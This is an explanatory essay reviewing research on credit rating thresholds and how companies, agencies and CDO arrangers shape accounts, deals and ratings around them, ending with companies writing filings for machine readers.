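Companies have good reasons to pay attention to rating thresholds. *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings* (Kisgen, 2012) lists American rules that stopped banks, savings institutions and insurers from buying bonds below a certain rating, or made them hold more capital against such bonds. In an earlier study, Kisgen and Philip Strahan estimated that these rules alone add 0.39 percentage points to a company's cost of debt for each notch lower in rating, or about 2 million dollars a year on 500 million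 of debt. Some contracts also require early repayment after a downgrade, and Enron, the energy company, faced 3.9 billion dollars of such payments. Ford lost its investment-grade rating in 2005, and by 2010 its executives were openly cutting debt to regain it.

### The thresholds in S&P's reports

*The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025) is the first systematic study of these thresholds. It uses more than 20,000 S&P reports on American companies from 2008 to 2020. The share of reports that gave a threshold rose from 9 per cent in 2007 to 70 per cent by 2012, as regulators and investors pressed the agencies after the financial crisis to explain their ratings better. The study covers two ratios. S&P sets a maximum for debt-to-EBITDA and a minimum for funds from operations (roughly the cash a company earns after interest and tax)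 as a percentage of debt. Marriott's minimum was 25 per cent.

Huang and colleagues used a language model, Grok-2, to find the thresholds in the text. When they checked 200 reports by hand, it had found 41 thresholds correctly, missed three and reported six that were not there, so about one in eight of those it reported was wrong. They give its accuracy as 97.75 per cent, but that figure includes all the cases where there was no threshold to find. Errors like these are more likely to obscure a pattern in the data than to create one.

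S&P's average limit on debt-to-EBITDA is 3.2 for companies rated BBB, 4.0 for BB and 5.6 for B. A company's rating and industry together explain about two thirds of the variation in limits, and much of the rest reflects S&P's judgement of the company. S&P sets stricter limits for companies with weak finances or volatile earnings. It sets looser ones for companies that issue a large share of the bonds it rates in their industry, and for companies in industries where its rival Fitch rates more of the bonds. Companies pay S&P to rate them, so it has a motive to be lenient with its largest clients and with those that could leave. Two equally risky companies may therefore get different advice.

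### Whether companies stay on the safe side

If companies try to avoid crossing their thresholds, an unusual number should end the year just on the safe side. Huang and colleagues found this pattern for both ratios. They found no significant jump when they repeated the test with placebo thresholds, each the average threshold of other companies with the same rating in the same industry.

The evidence is stronger for funds from operations than for debt-to-EBITDA. The test statistic for funds from operations was 2.64, which is significant at the 1 per cent level. For debt-to-EBITDA it was 1.64, which is barely significant at the 10 per cent level. The placebo gave 1.00, and chance could easily account for the difference between 1.64 and 1.00.

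Bunching also has more than one possible cause. A company may have repaid debt, postponed an acquisition or rearranged its accounts. S&P's analysts could also produce some of the bunching, because they set the threshold and adjust the reported figures that go into the ratio. An analyst who expects a company to end the year at 3.9 and sees no reason for a downgrade might well choose a threshold of 4.0.

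Huang and colleagues next asked whether companies with less room change more over the following year. They measured the room by

tightness = (debt-to-EBITDA − threshold) / standard deviation of the company's ratio over five years

A company with a ratio of 3.5, a threshold of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a tightness of −1, so a fairly ordinary bad year would take it to the threshold. At a tightness of 0, it is already at the threshold. For funds from operations, the subtraction is reversed so that a higher tightness always means less room.

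The table shows how much companies one unit apart in tightness on debt-to-EBITDA differ on average over the next year, after controlling for rating, industry, year and a dozen financial characteristics.

| Change over the next year | Company's own threshold | Placebo threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-EBITDA | −0.189 | −0.051 |
| Net borrowing, % of assets | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Net share issuance, % of assets | +0.2 | +0.1 |
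| Sales growth, percentage points | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| EBITDA, % of assets | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The first row means that a company's ratio would fall from 3.5 to about 3.3, or roughly 5 per cent. The ratio fell by 0.252 for speculative-grade companies and by 0.116 for investment-grade ones. This fits S&P Global Ratings' statement that financial risk carries more weight in speculative-grade ratings. Investment-grade companies kept more equity mainly by holding back dividends and share repurchases rather than by selling new shares.

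### Recovery after a bad year

Companies facing tight thresholds borrowed less and earned more, but part of this apparent improvement would show up even if no company had read its rating report.

Suppose a company owes 350 million, normally has EBITDA of 100 million a year, and has a debt-to-EBITDA threshold of 4.0. In a bad year its EBITDA falls to 87.5 million, which raises its ratio from 3.5 to 4.0. The next year its EBITDA returns to normal and the ratio falls back to 3.5. The company's tightness was high after the bad year, and its ratio, sales and profit then improved, even though its managers did nothing in response to the threshold.

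The placebo thresholds should reveal this effect, and they do predict some change, with figures in the table between about a quarter and a half of the real ones. Subtracting the placebo figures and attributing the rest to the real thresholds would probably overstate the thresholds' effect, because S&P sets a company's threshold with that company's usual finances in mind. A ratio close to the company's own threshold is therefore a good sign that the company has had an unusually bad year, while a ratio close to the industry average may be normal for it. The company's own threshold would predict a recovery better than the placebo even if it influenced no one.

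S&P may also know what a company is planning. After a large acquisition, managers often promise to pay down the debt over two years, and S&P may set a threshold that assumes they will. The threshold is then tight because S&P expects the ratio to fall, and the ratio falls as planned. Investors seem to think thresholds contain this kind of information. Huang and colleagues found that share and bond prices tended to do slightly worse when S&P published a tighter threshold, even after allowing for any simultaneous rating change. They suggest investors may take a tighter threshold as a sign of private bad news, or may dislike the company's loss of flexibility.

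The fall in borrowing is the best evidence that managers respond to the thresholds, because a company can recover from a bad year without changing how much it borrows. But companies with too much debt have reasons to borrow less whatever S&P publishes. To tell whether the thresholds caused the fall, a researcher would need thresholds that changed for reasons unrelated to the company, perhaps because S&P assigned it a stricter analyst.

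### What happens after a breach

Companies with tighter thresholds were also more likely to breach them. One more unit of tightness raised the chance of a breach the next year by 3.1 percentage points for debt-to-EBITDA and 9.1 points for funds from operations, compared with average breach rates of about 23 and 24 per cent. These companies started closer to their thresholds, so they may still have tried to avoid a breach, but any such efforts did not make up for the smaller margin.

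S&P took negative action within a year of about 32 per cent of breaches, either by downgrading the company or by lowering its outlook, the agency's published view of where the rating is heading. The rate was 15 per cent when there was no breach and 18 per cent overall. A company that stays within its thresholds is therefore less likely to face negative action, but staying within them does not guarantee that it will avoid one. Because most companies do not breach, about two thirds of all negative actions were against companies that had stayed within their thresholds.

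The wording of the reports helps explain both results. In 2014 S&P said it might downgrade American Tower, which owns mobile phone masts, if the company's debt-to-EBITDA were to "remain above 6x or higher". A brief breach would not meet that condition. In 2013 S&P gave PNM Resources, an electricity company, a limit of 5, but added that poor handling of regulators could lower the rating before any ratio got worse.

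Avoiding a breach would probably reduce the risk of a downgrade by less than the raw gap of 17 percentage points. Companies that breached were also getting worse in other ways, and when Huang and colleagues allowed for this, the gap shrank to 9.3 points. It may be smaller still for a company that gets under the limit only for the day of its annual accounts. For each additional consecutive year that a company went on to breach over the following three years, its current chance of negative action was 9.1 points higher. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that S&P looks ahead. Part of the link could run the other way, since a downgrade makes borrowing more expensive and so makes later breaches more likely.

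Huang and colleagues tracked companies' ratios and ratings but did not measure defaults, so the study does not show whether companies that responded to a tight threshold were more likely to repay their lenders. A company with less debt and higher earnings is probably safer, but the study did not test this.

### Cutting research to reach a round number

Taylor Begley studied a less welcome response in *Real costs of corporate credit ratings* (2015). Besides thresholds for individual companies, agencies publish general guidelines, which put the boundaries between levels of debt-to-EBITDA at round numbers such as 2.0 and 3.0. There is no economic reason for a company to become much safer when its ratio falls from 3.1 to 2.9. But Begley found that companies on the favourable side of a boundary were more likely to get higher ratings than similar companies on the other side, which gives companies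 just above a boundary an incentive to get below it.

The incentive should be strongest shortly before a company sells bonds, when its rating helps to set the interest rate. Begley therefore compared companies that were close to a boundary in that period with similar companies that were not. Those close to a boundary were more likely to cut spending on research and development and on overheads such as advertising and staff training. Afterwards, their innovation, profitability and Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets, were more likely to decline.

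CPA Practice Advisor's *How Trying to Improve a Business' Credit Rating Can Hurt Profits* (2014) gives figures from an earlier version of the study:

| Outcome for companies near a boundary | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|
| Cut research and development | 40% more likely |
| Cut overheads | 10% more likely |
| Fall in patent citations | 25% more likely |
| Fall in return on operating assets | 12% more likely |
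| Fall in return on equity | 10% more likely |

These are relative figures. If 25 per cent of ordinary companies cut research before a bond sale, and companies near a boundary were 40 per cent more likely to do so, 35 per cent of those near a boundary would cut it. One in ten of them would therefore have made a cut they would not otherwise have made. Relative to the comparison group, research spending fell by 10 per cent and overheads by 3 per cent.

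Cuts of that size can move a ratio only a little. For example, a company with debt of 310 million and EBITDA of 100 million has a ratio of 3.1. If it spends 30 million on research, cutting that by 10 per cent adds 3 million to EBITDA and lowers the ratio to 3.01. If it also spends 50 million on overheads, cutting those by 3 per cent adds another 1.5 million and lowers the ratio to 2.97. The same cuts would leave a company that started at 3.4 still above 3. This makes Begley's explanation more believable, because only companies close to a boundary could gain from such small cuts, and those companies were more likely to make them.

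The later decline is harder to attribute to the cuts. Managers who expect a product to fail may stop paying for research on it, and profits will then fall whether or not the company is near a boundary. The fact that the boundaries are round numbers partly answers this objection, since companies with poor prospects have no obvious reason to cluster just above 3.0. But Begley did not assign ratios to companies at random, and a company that sells bonds when its ratio is just above a boundary may differ from one that can wait.

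In its rating handbook, as quoted by CPA Practice Advisor, S&P says that it does not encourage companies to run themselves "with an eye toward a specific rating" and that aiming for a very high rating can mean giving up good opportunities.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Huang and colleagues describe companies that become financially stronger under pressure from a threshold, while Begley describes companies that damage themselves. Both could be right about the same company. Cutting research by 3 million raises its EBITDA by 3 million that year. Huang and colleagues looked one year ahead, so they would count this as better performance. Begley looked at the years after the bond sale, when the lost research would start to matter. Huang and colleagues do not report research spending or overheads, so the higher earnings they found may come partly from the kinds of cuts that Begley found.

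Cuts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Sales also grew faster at companies with tight thresholds, and companies don't usually sell more by spending less on advertising. A recovery from a bad year would more easily explain the faster growth.

The companies were also in different positions. A company that wants to avoid a downgrade can put off borrowing. A company about to sell bonds is often adding to its debt, so to lower its ratio it has to raise its earnings, and cutting research is among the quickest ways to do that. On this reading, a published threshold encourages improvement when a company can easily reduce its borrowing, and harmful cuts when it cannot. That would be an example of Miller and colleagues' theoretical result that the same rule can reward either response, depending on which is easier.

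Borrowing less is safer for lenders than cutting research spending. The research cuts may help lenders whose bonds fall due soon and harm those whose bonds fall due later. Shareholders seem to lose, judging by the fall in Tobin's Q. Adding research spending and later defaults to Huang and colleagues' data, and following each company for five years instead of one, would show much more clearly how common each response is.

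Begley counts the distortions as a drawback of publishing rating criteria. But if the criteria were secret, companies would still have an incentive to get a better rating, and they could guess at round-number thresholds from past ratings. They would also lose the warning that Huang and colleagues think helps them act in time.

### When the agency changes its method

In most studies so far, a company's finances and its distance from a threshold change together. A few researchers have avoided this problem by studying cases where an agency revised its method, which changed how companies looked without any change in the companies themselves.

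Moody's, another large agency, adjusts the debt that companies report before it calculates their leverage, or debt as a share of their capital. It adds items such as pension deficits and leases. Kisgen's example is a company rated BBB whose reported leverage stays at 50 per cent while Moody's adjusted figure rises from 55 to 60 per cent. Companies in this position tended to borrow less and grow more slowly the next year. Their managers would have had no reason to react if ratings did not matter to them. For every 1 per cent increase in adjusted leverage, companies rated from BB to BBB, close to the line between speculative and investment grade, issued 0.6 per cent less debt. In many of the tests, companies further from that line did not react.

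Moody's might raise an adjustment because it has noticed a real problem, so Kisgen also looked at February 2006, when Moody's changed how it treated pensions, leases and hybrid securities, which combine features of debt and shares. The new method was more favourable to companies with pension deficits. Among these, the companies whose adjusted leverage fell most issued about 6 per cent more debt the next year, as a share of their capital, than those without a favourable change, and their assets grew 9 per cent more. Some of their pension deficits may also have actually shrunk, for instance through investment gains, which would have made extra borrowing more reasonable.

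A second revision, in July 2013, provides a cleaner test. Moody's had counted speculative-grade companies' preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend but never has to be repaid, as half debt and half equity. When it published *Debt and Equity Treatment for Hybrid Instruments of Speculative-Grade Nonfinancial Companies*, it began counting preferred stock entirely as equity. Cesare Fracassi and Gregory Weitzner compared the 44 speculative-grade companies with preferred stock to the other 431. McCombs School of Business' *Credit Ratings Can Shape Corporate Financial Decisions* reports that the 44 companies' average leverage, as Moody's measured it, fell overnight from 61.9 to 57.1 per cent, equivalent to a rating one notch higher.

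Over the rest of 2013, the companies borrowed 22 per cent more on average, and their assets and equipment grew by 8 per cent. Their leverage rose by 3.1 percentage points compared with the other companies, roughly two thirds of the 4.8 points that the revision had given them, if the two measures of leverage are comparable. Their share prices rose by 2.8 per cent, but according to Fracassi the value of their debt fell. Part of the shareholders' gain came from existing lenders, who now had claims on more indebted companies.

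The same revision could hurt other companies. Moody's had used five categories, which counted from 0 to 100 per cent of a hybrid as equity (Harrison, 2013, *Moody's takes hard line on junk hybrid issuers*). It now treated each hybrid as either all debt or all equity, so one that used to count partly as equity could become all debt. If companies respond to unfavourable changes in how they are rated as well as favourable ones, those that lost equity credit should have reduced their borrowing.

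S&P revised its rating method in November 2013 and named the companies whose ratings changed as a result. Alanis, Payne and Picard (2020), in *Managing for Ratings*, counted 44 upgrades and six downgrades among American companies. They matched 31 of the upgraded companies with similar ones and compared how each group changed. The upgraded companies issued more debt relative to equity, paid lower yields on new bonds, invested more and bought back more of their own shares. The evidence that they also ran down their cash was weaker. Their share prices rose, but in a group of 31 the rise could have been due to chance.

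These companies got a better score without changing any input, and bond buyers rewarded them for it. The buyers may have been right, since the new criteria may have been more accurate. Preferred stock is less dangerous to a company than debt because missing a dividend cannot put it in default. For the question of advice, it matters more that the companies then borrowed, invested and paid money to shareholders instead of keeping the improved rating as a margin of safety.

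A company that games its rating may do the same. In the earlier debt-to-EBITDA example, moving 50 million of debt out of the reported figure lowered the ratio from 4.0 to 3.5. If the company then borrows another 50 million, the agency measures its ratio as 4.0 again, but it owes 4.5 times its EBITDA. Without the gaming it would have stopped at 4.0, so in this case gaming changes the outcome by making default more likely.

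### Who pays when ratings are too generous or too strict

Agencies can also be too optimistic about companies in general. Wang and Weitzner (2024), in *The Impact of Beliefs on Credit Markets*, measured an agency's optimism by comparing its forecasts of credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, with the average of other forecasters. More optimistic agencies issued higher ratings, although their forecasts were no better at predicting spreads. Companies responded by borrowing and investing more. Their bonds started with low yields and then gave poor returns, so the agency's mistake hurt the investors who bought them. Agencies also became more optimistic when their head economists' homes and other property rose in value, which has little to do with whether a given company will repay.

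*Corporate Financial Policies in Overvalued Credit Markets* (Harford, Martos-Vila and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) estimated that companies spent about 75 per cent of the money they raised because of over-optimistic ratings on capital spending and cash acquisitions. Some of these investments may have been worthwhile and short of funding. They could have made the companies more or less able to repay, depending on how they turned out.

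Strict ratings, by contrast, can hold back sound companies. Agencies have often refused to rate a company above its own government. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha, Ferreira and Restrepo, 2017) found that when agencies downgraded companies because their country's rating had fallen, those companies cut investment and borrowing compared with similar companies that the limit did not affect. Advice about debt-to-EBITDA could not have helped them, because the government's finances caused the downgrade.

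Agencies can also tighten their standards for every company. CFA Institute (2014) summarises research by Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo, who found that between 1985 and 2009, agencies gave steadily lower ratings to companies with the same characteristics, even though defaults became less frequent. Companies that the stricter standards affected most borrowed less and grew more slowly. The researchers conclude from the fall in defaults that the tightening was not entirely justified. But stricter ratings may have caused some of that fall by leading companies to borrow less. In that case the companies became safer but grew more slowly, a burden similar to that on qualified borrowers in Milli and colleagues' model, who have to meet a higher threshold.

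## How accounts, deals and filings are arranged to suit the rater

A company can stay under a debt threshold by postponing an acquisition, which changes its finances, or by changing only the figures it reports, which leaves its lenders with the same risk as before. Rating agencies expect companies to change their figures, and they correct many of the accounts they receive, so this works only where the corrections miss or only partly undo the change. It also works better if the agency is reluctant to be strict with a company that pays for its own rating.

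### Borrowing earnings from next year

A company's earnings differ from the cash it takes in. If it delivers goods in December and the customer pays in March, the sale counts towards December's earnings. Accountants call the gap between earnings and cash flow "accruals". The size of the gap depends partly on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay.

Suppose a company has debt of 400 million and EBITDA of 100 million after setting aside 10 million for bills its customers may not pay. If its managers set aside only 4 million, EBITDA rises to 106 million and debt-to-EBITDA falls from 4.0 to 3.8, though customers are no more likely to pay. If 10 million of those bills do go unpaid, the company has to charge the other 6 million the next year. If it also sets aside 10 million for that year's bills and nothing else changes, EBITDA would be 94 million and the ratio 4.3.

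The lower estimate also improves S&P's other main ratio, funds from operations as a percentage of debt, because both ratios start from EBITDA. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a second input can discourage gaming, but not when one manipulation improves both inputs.

Researchers call this accruals-based earnings management. In "real" earnings management, managers change what the company does. They might offer discounts in December to bring January's sales forward, or cut research, as *Real costs of corporate credit ratings* found among companies near a threshold.

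In *Firms' use of accounting discretion to influence their credit ratings*, Alissa, Bonsall and colleagues (2013) tested whether companies use both methods to reach their expected rating, the one predicted by a statistical model fitted to the ratings and characteristics of many companies. If companies of similar size, profit and debt mostly have a BBB rating, a company with BB+ is below its expected rating.

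Nobody outside the company can see how far managers have bent an estimate, so researchers work that out from a model too. A common measure is

abnormal accruals = actual accruals − accruals predicted from sales growth, fixed assets and similar facts

For real earnings management, they look for unusual production, cash flow or spending.

Alissa and colleagues found that companies below their expected rating tended to use methods that raise earnings, while those above it tended to use methods that lower them. Their results suggest that this may have helped the companies move towards the expected rating.

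Both estimates are the part of a company's figures that a model doesn't predict, and that part can include more than earnings management. A company that has just won a large order will have many unpaid invoices, so its accruals will look abnormally high. If it also deserves an upgrade, the data will look like earnings management followed by a better rating, even though the company didn't manage its earnings.

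The expected rating also has to come from figures that predate the abnormal accruals. If a researcher predicts it from earnings that already include them, high accruals will raise the predicted rating and make the company look underrated, while low accruals will make it look overrated. That would produce the pattern Alissa and colleagues found even if managers never thought about ratings.

Even if managers did raise earnings to get a better rating, they may not have misled the agency. The agency may have underrated a company that falls below its expected rating, in which case higher reported earnings make the rating more accurate. Or the company may have a weakness that the agency has noticed but the model omits, in which case a better rating leaves lenders with too little interest for the risk. Data on earnings and ratings alone are not enough to tell which is true.

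### Companies under review

A credit watch gives researchers a clearer starting date. When an agency places a company on negative watch, it announces that it is considering a downgrade, and managers have a short time to persuade the agency against it. Hill, Korczak and Wang (2018), in *The Use of Earnings and Operations Management to Avoid Credit Rating Downgrades*, studied 1,229 S&P credit watches between 1989 and 2011. Companies that managed their earnings during the watch, through either accounting choices or changes to operations, were more likely to keep their rating, and they tended to use both methods together.

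The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American rules on financial reporting in 2002. After that, only real earnings management was still significantly linked with keeping the rating. Hill and colleagues attribute the change to agencies becoming more cautious under closer regulation. If so, the law stopped companies from protecting their ratings by altering only the accounts, but they could still do so through real earnings management, which can damage the business.

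In the year after the watch, the accounts of companies that had kept their rating got worse, as one would expect when companies have reported future earnings early. But they got no worse than those of the downgraded companies, and the companies that had kept their rating later received fewer downgrades and more upgrades. Hill and colleagues conclude that the companies did not mislead the agency. They argue that only managers who expect a recovery can risk reporting future earnings early, so the agency can correctly infer from the higher figure what those managers privately know.

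According to Hill and colleagues, a 2017 study of 458 Moody's credit watches by Liu and others reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Liu and others also found that companies that managed their earnings kept their ratings, but they took the later decline in the accounts as a sign of opportunism that the agencies could not or would not uncover. Hill and colleagues repeated their own analysis for the same years, 1992 to 2006, and still found better ratings afterwards.

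Later ratings can't easily settle the disagreement, because the agency that may have been misled also issues those. An agency that has just confirmed a rating may be slow to admit a mistake, and one year is a short time to wait for it to do so. Companies that kept their rating were also probably healthier than those that lost it. A fairer comparison would follow two groups that both kept their rating, one with managed earnings and one without, until some of the companies defaulted. If the group with managed earnings defaulted more often, its lenders would have lost money because of the confirmed ratings.

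### What the agencies put back

Lee and Schantl (2017) contrast evidence that companies distort their accounts before a rating decision with evidence that agencies are unusually good at reading accounts. Most of the evidence about agencies comes from Pepa Kraft, who obtained the figures Moody's uses after correcting companies' reported numbers.

Moody's corrections mostly add items such as pension deficits and leases to debt. A company that leases its shops for ten years owes rent much as a borrower owes repayments, but under the American accounting rules of the time many leases did not appear on the balance sheet. When Moody's adds a lease to debt, it also adds the leased property to assets. If a company reports assets of 1,000 million and debt of 350 million, and Moody's values its leases at 100 million, debt rises from 35 to 41 per cent of assets. Moody's also treats a company that has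 sold its unpaid invoices as having borrowed against them if the company still bears the risk that customers won't pay.

Kraft (2015), in *Rating Agency Adjustments to GAAP Financial Statements and Their Effect on Ratings*, reports that corrections of this kind raised the ratio of debt to assets by 70 per cent on average and lowered interest coverage, the number of times earnings cover interest payments, by 27 per cent. A few industries account for much of the 70 per cent average. Hill and colleagues give the median increase in Kraft's debt ratio as 20 per cent, and in Kraft's 2011 draft the typical restaurant company had leases worth about half its total assets, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for some utilities.

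The 2011 draft also shows how much the corrections affect a rating. Kraft compared three grades for each company: the one Moody's scoring grid gives for the reported figures, the one it gives after corrections and other mainly numerical factors, and the actual rating. The corrections and other mainly numerical factors lowered the grade by 0.38 notches on average. Analysts' judgements about matters such as management, governance and aggressive accounting lowered it by another 0.40 notches.

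This is good evidence that moving debt off the balance sheet, as in the earlier example with the ratio of 3.5, often does little to improve a company's rating from Moody's. It is weaker evidence about managed earnings. According to Hill and colleagues, Kraft found that Moody's corrections changed the median return on assets by only about 2 per cent and the median operating margin by 3.4 per cent. An analyst can still mark a company down for aggressive accounting, but only if they suspect it.

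Kraft used bond prices to check whether the corrections measure real risk. Companies with larger upward corrections to their debt paid more to borrow, and the corrected figures explained the interest on new bonds better than the reported ones did. But bond buyers see the rating, and regulations make some of them follow it, so the corrections could affect interest rates through the rating even if they measured risk poorly. Later defaults are a better check. Bonsall, Koharki and colleagues (2023), in *Do Rating Agencies Behave Defensively for Higher Risk Issuers?*, found that agencies' judgement-based adjustments become more accurate as a company's risk of default grows.

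Corrections also depend on what a company discloses. Kraft writes in a draft that after Enron collapsed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused rating analysts of paying too little attention to detail and failing to probe obscure passages in the company's filings. An agency can add back a lease it finds in a footnote, but it does not audit the accounts, so it has much less protection against misreporting.

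A change in pension accounting exposed another flaw. The new American standard, SFAS 158, required companies to put on the balance sheet a pension item that they had previously disclosed elsewhere. Agencies had said that such a move would make virtually no difference because they already corrected for the item. *The Real Effects of Financial Statement Recognition* (2020) found that companies with an extra pension liability under the standard ended up with higher ratings and less debt in the agencies' corrected accounts. These companies had not gamed their ratings, which had been unfairly low because the old corrections overlooked one feature of pension accounting.

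### When the rating sets the interest rate

Some loan contracts tie the interest rate directly to the borrower's credit rating. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) gives the example of a 2.25 billion dollar loan facility to Disney in 2005. Disney would pay 0.13 percentage points above a benchmark rate with an S&P rating of A or A+, and 0.14 points with a rating of A-. A downgrade from A to A- would immediately raise its interest by up to 225,000 dollars a year.

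Such contracts give borrowers a reason to manage their accounts. The American Accounting Association describes research by Xia Zhang, who found that these borrowers manage both accruals and reported cash flow and that rating agencies do not fully correct for it. According to the research, the companies save substantially on interest, at their lenders' expense. Khurana, Pereira and Zhang (2013) found in *Cash Flow Management and Bond Rating Quality* that managed cash flow also affects the quality of American bond ratings. Kisgen reports that companies with rating triggers in their bond contracts reacted especially strongly when Moody's changed its adjustments.

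But the agency also has a reason to avoid the downgrade, because the borrower is its customer. Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, found that Moody's adjustments were more favorable to companies with rating-linked loans than to others, including among companies that had suffered economic shocks. An agency can therefore be lenient through the same adjustments that limit gaming by companies.

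Herpfer and Maturana tried to isolate this leniency by comparing each company with itself over the life of a loan, because the cost of its next downgrade changes as it moves up or down the contract's scale. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in each quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a fall of 26 per cent, from about 2.6 to 1.9 per cent. The effect was larger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate, especially for clients likely to be more profitable.

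Hidden bad news could produce the same pattern, since a company with more to lose has more reason to conceal it. Herpfer and Maturana therefore studied a collapse in commodity prices, which visibly hurt some borrowers. Agencies were still slower to downgrade those that stood to lose more from a downgrade. The companies had not been cutting their debt to avoid downgrades, and among companies with the same rating, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default by a standard measure. This evidence suggests that the agencies were lenient, although it doesn't rule out the manipulation that Zhang found in the same type of contract.

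The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the conflict of interest, because they charged a spread over the benchmark rate that was about 6 per cent higher where the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them sooner. Investors who bought them later, such as mutual funds, received much less extra yield for the same conflict of interest, so Herpfer and Maturana conclude that the least informed investors probably lose most. Agencies behaved in much the same way from 2001 to 2016, despite large legal settlements with the US government over ratings issued before the financial crisis.

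### Deals designed with the agency's software

Those settlements concerned structured debt, where the borrower is a pool of loans that a bank has assembled rather than a business with a history. The bank can choose every input before anyone issues a rating.

In a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a specially created company buys loans or bonds and pays for them by selling its own debt in layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) describes a 300-million-dollar deal called Octagon V, whose loans had an average rating of BB-. The top tranche, rated AAA, made up 236 million dollars, or 79 per cent of the deal. The other tranches would absorb the first 64 million dollars of losses. If half of every defaulted loan were recovered, about 42 per cent of the pool could default before the top tranche lost any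 principal.

The gap between BB- loans and AAA debt is therefore not proof of gaming, since the lower tranches really do protect the top one. The rating depends on how likely it is that losses will be large enough to get through them. S&P simulated defaults in the pool and looked for a default rate, the SDR or "scenario default rate", such that

P(share of the pool that defaults > SDR) ≤ default rate of corporate bonds with the desired rating

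For AAA bonds over seven years, the rate on the right was 0.14 per cent. The arranging bank then ran its own cash-flow simulations to find how many defaults each tranche could survive. Benmelech and Dlugosz collected both figures from S&P's reports on deals backed mainly by company loans. These are the medians:

| Rating sought | Defaults the tranche had to survive | Defaults it could survive |
|---|---|---|
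| AAA | 40.6% | 48.5% |
| AA | 36.9% | 43.5% |
| A | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| BBB | 26.2% | 28.2% |
| BB | 20.3% | 24.1% |

S&P gave arrangers its software, CDO Evaluator, for free. One of its outputs, "excess collateral", was the percentage of the pool that an arranger could remove, or had to add, to leave just enough support for a given rating. If it was 3 per cent for a 300-million-dollar pool, the arranger could remove 9 million dollars of loans and keep the rating. This closely resembles algorithmic recourse as Ustun and colleagues later described it, except that the software also showed how much weaker a pool could get without losing its rating. An arranger could try one pool after another, much as some bank staff try different figures for a loan applicant.

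The software's assumptions determined which changes would help. It estimated the chance that a loan would default from its rating, type and maturity. An arranger choosing between two B+ loans of the same type and maturity could therefore pick the one with the higher interest rate without raising the estimated risk, even if the market charged more for that loan because it was riskier.

The assumption about how often loans default together mattered even more. Take 100 loans that each have a 20 per cent chance of default. If they default independently, the chance of more than 41 defaults is less than one in a million. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance of a recession, and each loan has a 56 per cent chance of default in a recession and 16 per cent otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 20 per cent, but the chance of more than 41 defaults rises to about one in ten. From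 late 2005, S&P's software assumed a correlation of 0.15 between companies in the same sector and 0.05 between sectors. A pool whose loans were more closely correlated than the software assumed would get the same rating despite being riskier.

Benmelech and Dlugosz document that arrangers had the means and the motive for this kind of search. They did not observe anyone doing it, but infer it partly from how alike the deals were, since arrangers using the same software to find the cheapest AAA deal would tend to arrive at similar designs. Of 531 deals, 63 per cent used one of four combinations of ratings, and about 71 per cent of the debt by value was rated AAA, although the loans behind it had an average rating of B+.

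Investors' tastes could also have made the deals uniform, and two details suggest that they explain at least some of the uniformity. Many deals limited complex securities to 5 per cent of the pool, although this limit earned no extra credit in the rating model. The typical AAA tranche in the table could also survive 8 percentage points more defaults than its rating required, whereas an arranger who trimmed the deal to the minimum would have left no margin. The BBB tranches had a margin of 2 points, which fits better with the idea that arrangers searched for the minimum.

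These loan-backed deals held up fairly well at first. By early 2009, the downgrades had mostly hit the middle tranches, whose buyers were the first holders of rated debt to bear losses in value. CDOs backed by mortgages and other securities did far worse.

### What the agency added to its own model

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs of various kinds, issued between 1997 and 2007. They too report that arrangers had free access to the rating software and often knew the probable result before asking for a rating. Their main finding, however, concerns what one major agency did after running its own model. The following identity separates the two problems:

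AAA share sold − share the risk justifies = (model's share − share the risk justifies) + (AAA share sold − model's share)

The first bracket contains errors in the model and any gaming that exploits them, and the second contains the agency's own adjustments. Griffin and Tang measured the second and found that the AAA tranches the agency allowed were an average of 12.1 per cent of the deal larger than its model implied.

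| Deals, ordered by the model's AAA share | Model's AAA share | Added by the agency | AAA share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 26.8% | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | about 0% | 85.3% |

The agency made the largest additions to the model's results for the weakest deals. If arrangers had achieved these ratings only by gaming the software, those results would already have been high and the agency would have had nothing to add.

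Griffin and Tang found that insurance, liquidity support, additional collateral and the managers' experience did not explain the agency's additions. Deals with larger additions also suffered more downgrades by July 2009. One would expect the opposite if the additions reflected strengths the model missed, such as the extra interest a pool earns. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), also reports more severe downgrades for these deals.

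The 2009 draft describes a second departure, from the agency's published default standards. Before April 2007, only 1.4 per cent of AAA tranches met the standard for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. New deals began to comply around the start of that month. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and been worth 20.1 per cent less. Over all 916 deals, that comes to 86 billion dollars. This is an estimate of how much investors overpaid, based on the difference in yield between AAA and BBB debt, not a count of their eventual losses.

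Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of the same agency. The department that issued ratings used more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored deals afterwards, and the deals that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded. The agency had more cautious estimates of its own, so arrangers had not simply misled it.

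Arrangers still contributed to the leniency by putting pressure on the agencies. Deal documents typically made a minimum rating a condition of the sale, and an arranger who disagreed with one agency could pay a small fee and go to another. This pressure needs a different remedy from gaming of the model. Keeping the software secret might make it harder to search for weak spots in the model, but it would not stop an agency from adding 27 percentage points to the result.

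### Filings written for machine readers

Companies also try to influence scores other than ratings. Investors use programs to read company reports and score their tone, often by counting words from a list. A company can improve this score without earning more money by writing "costs exceeded revenue" instead of "made a loss".

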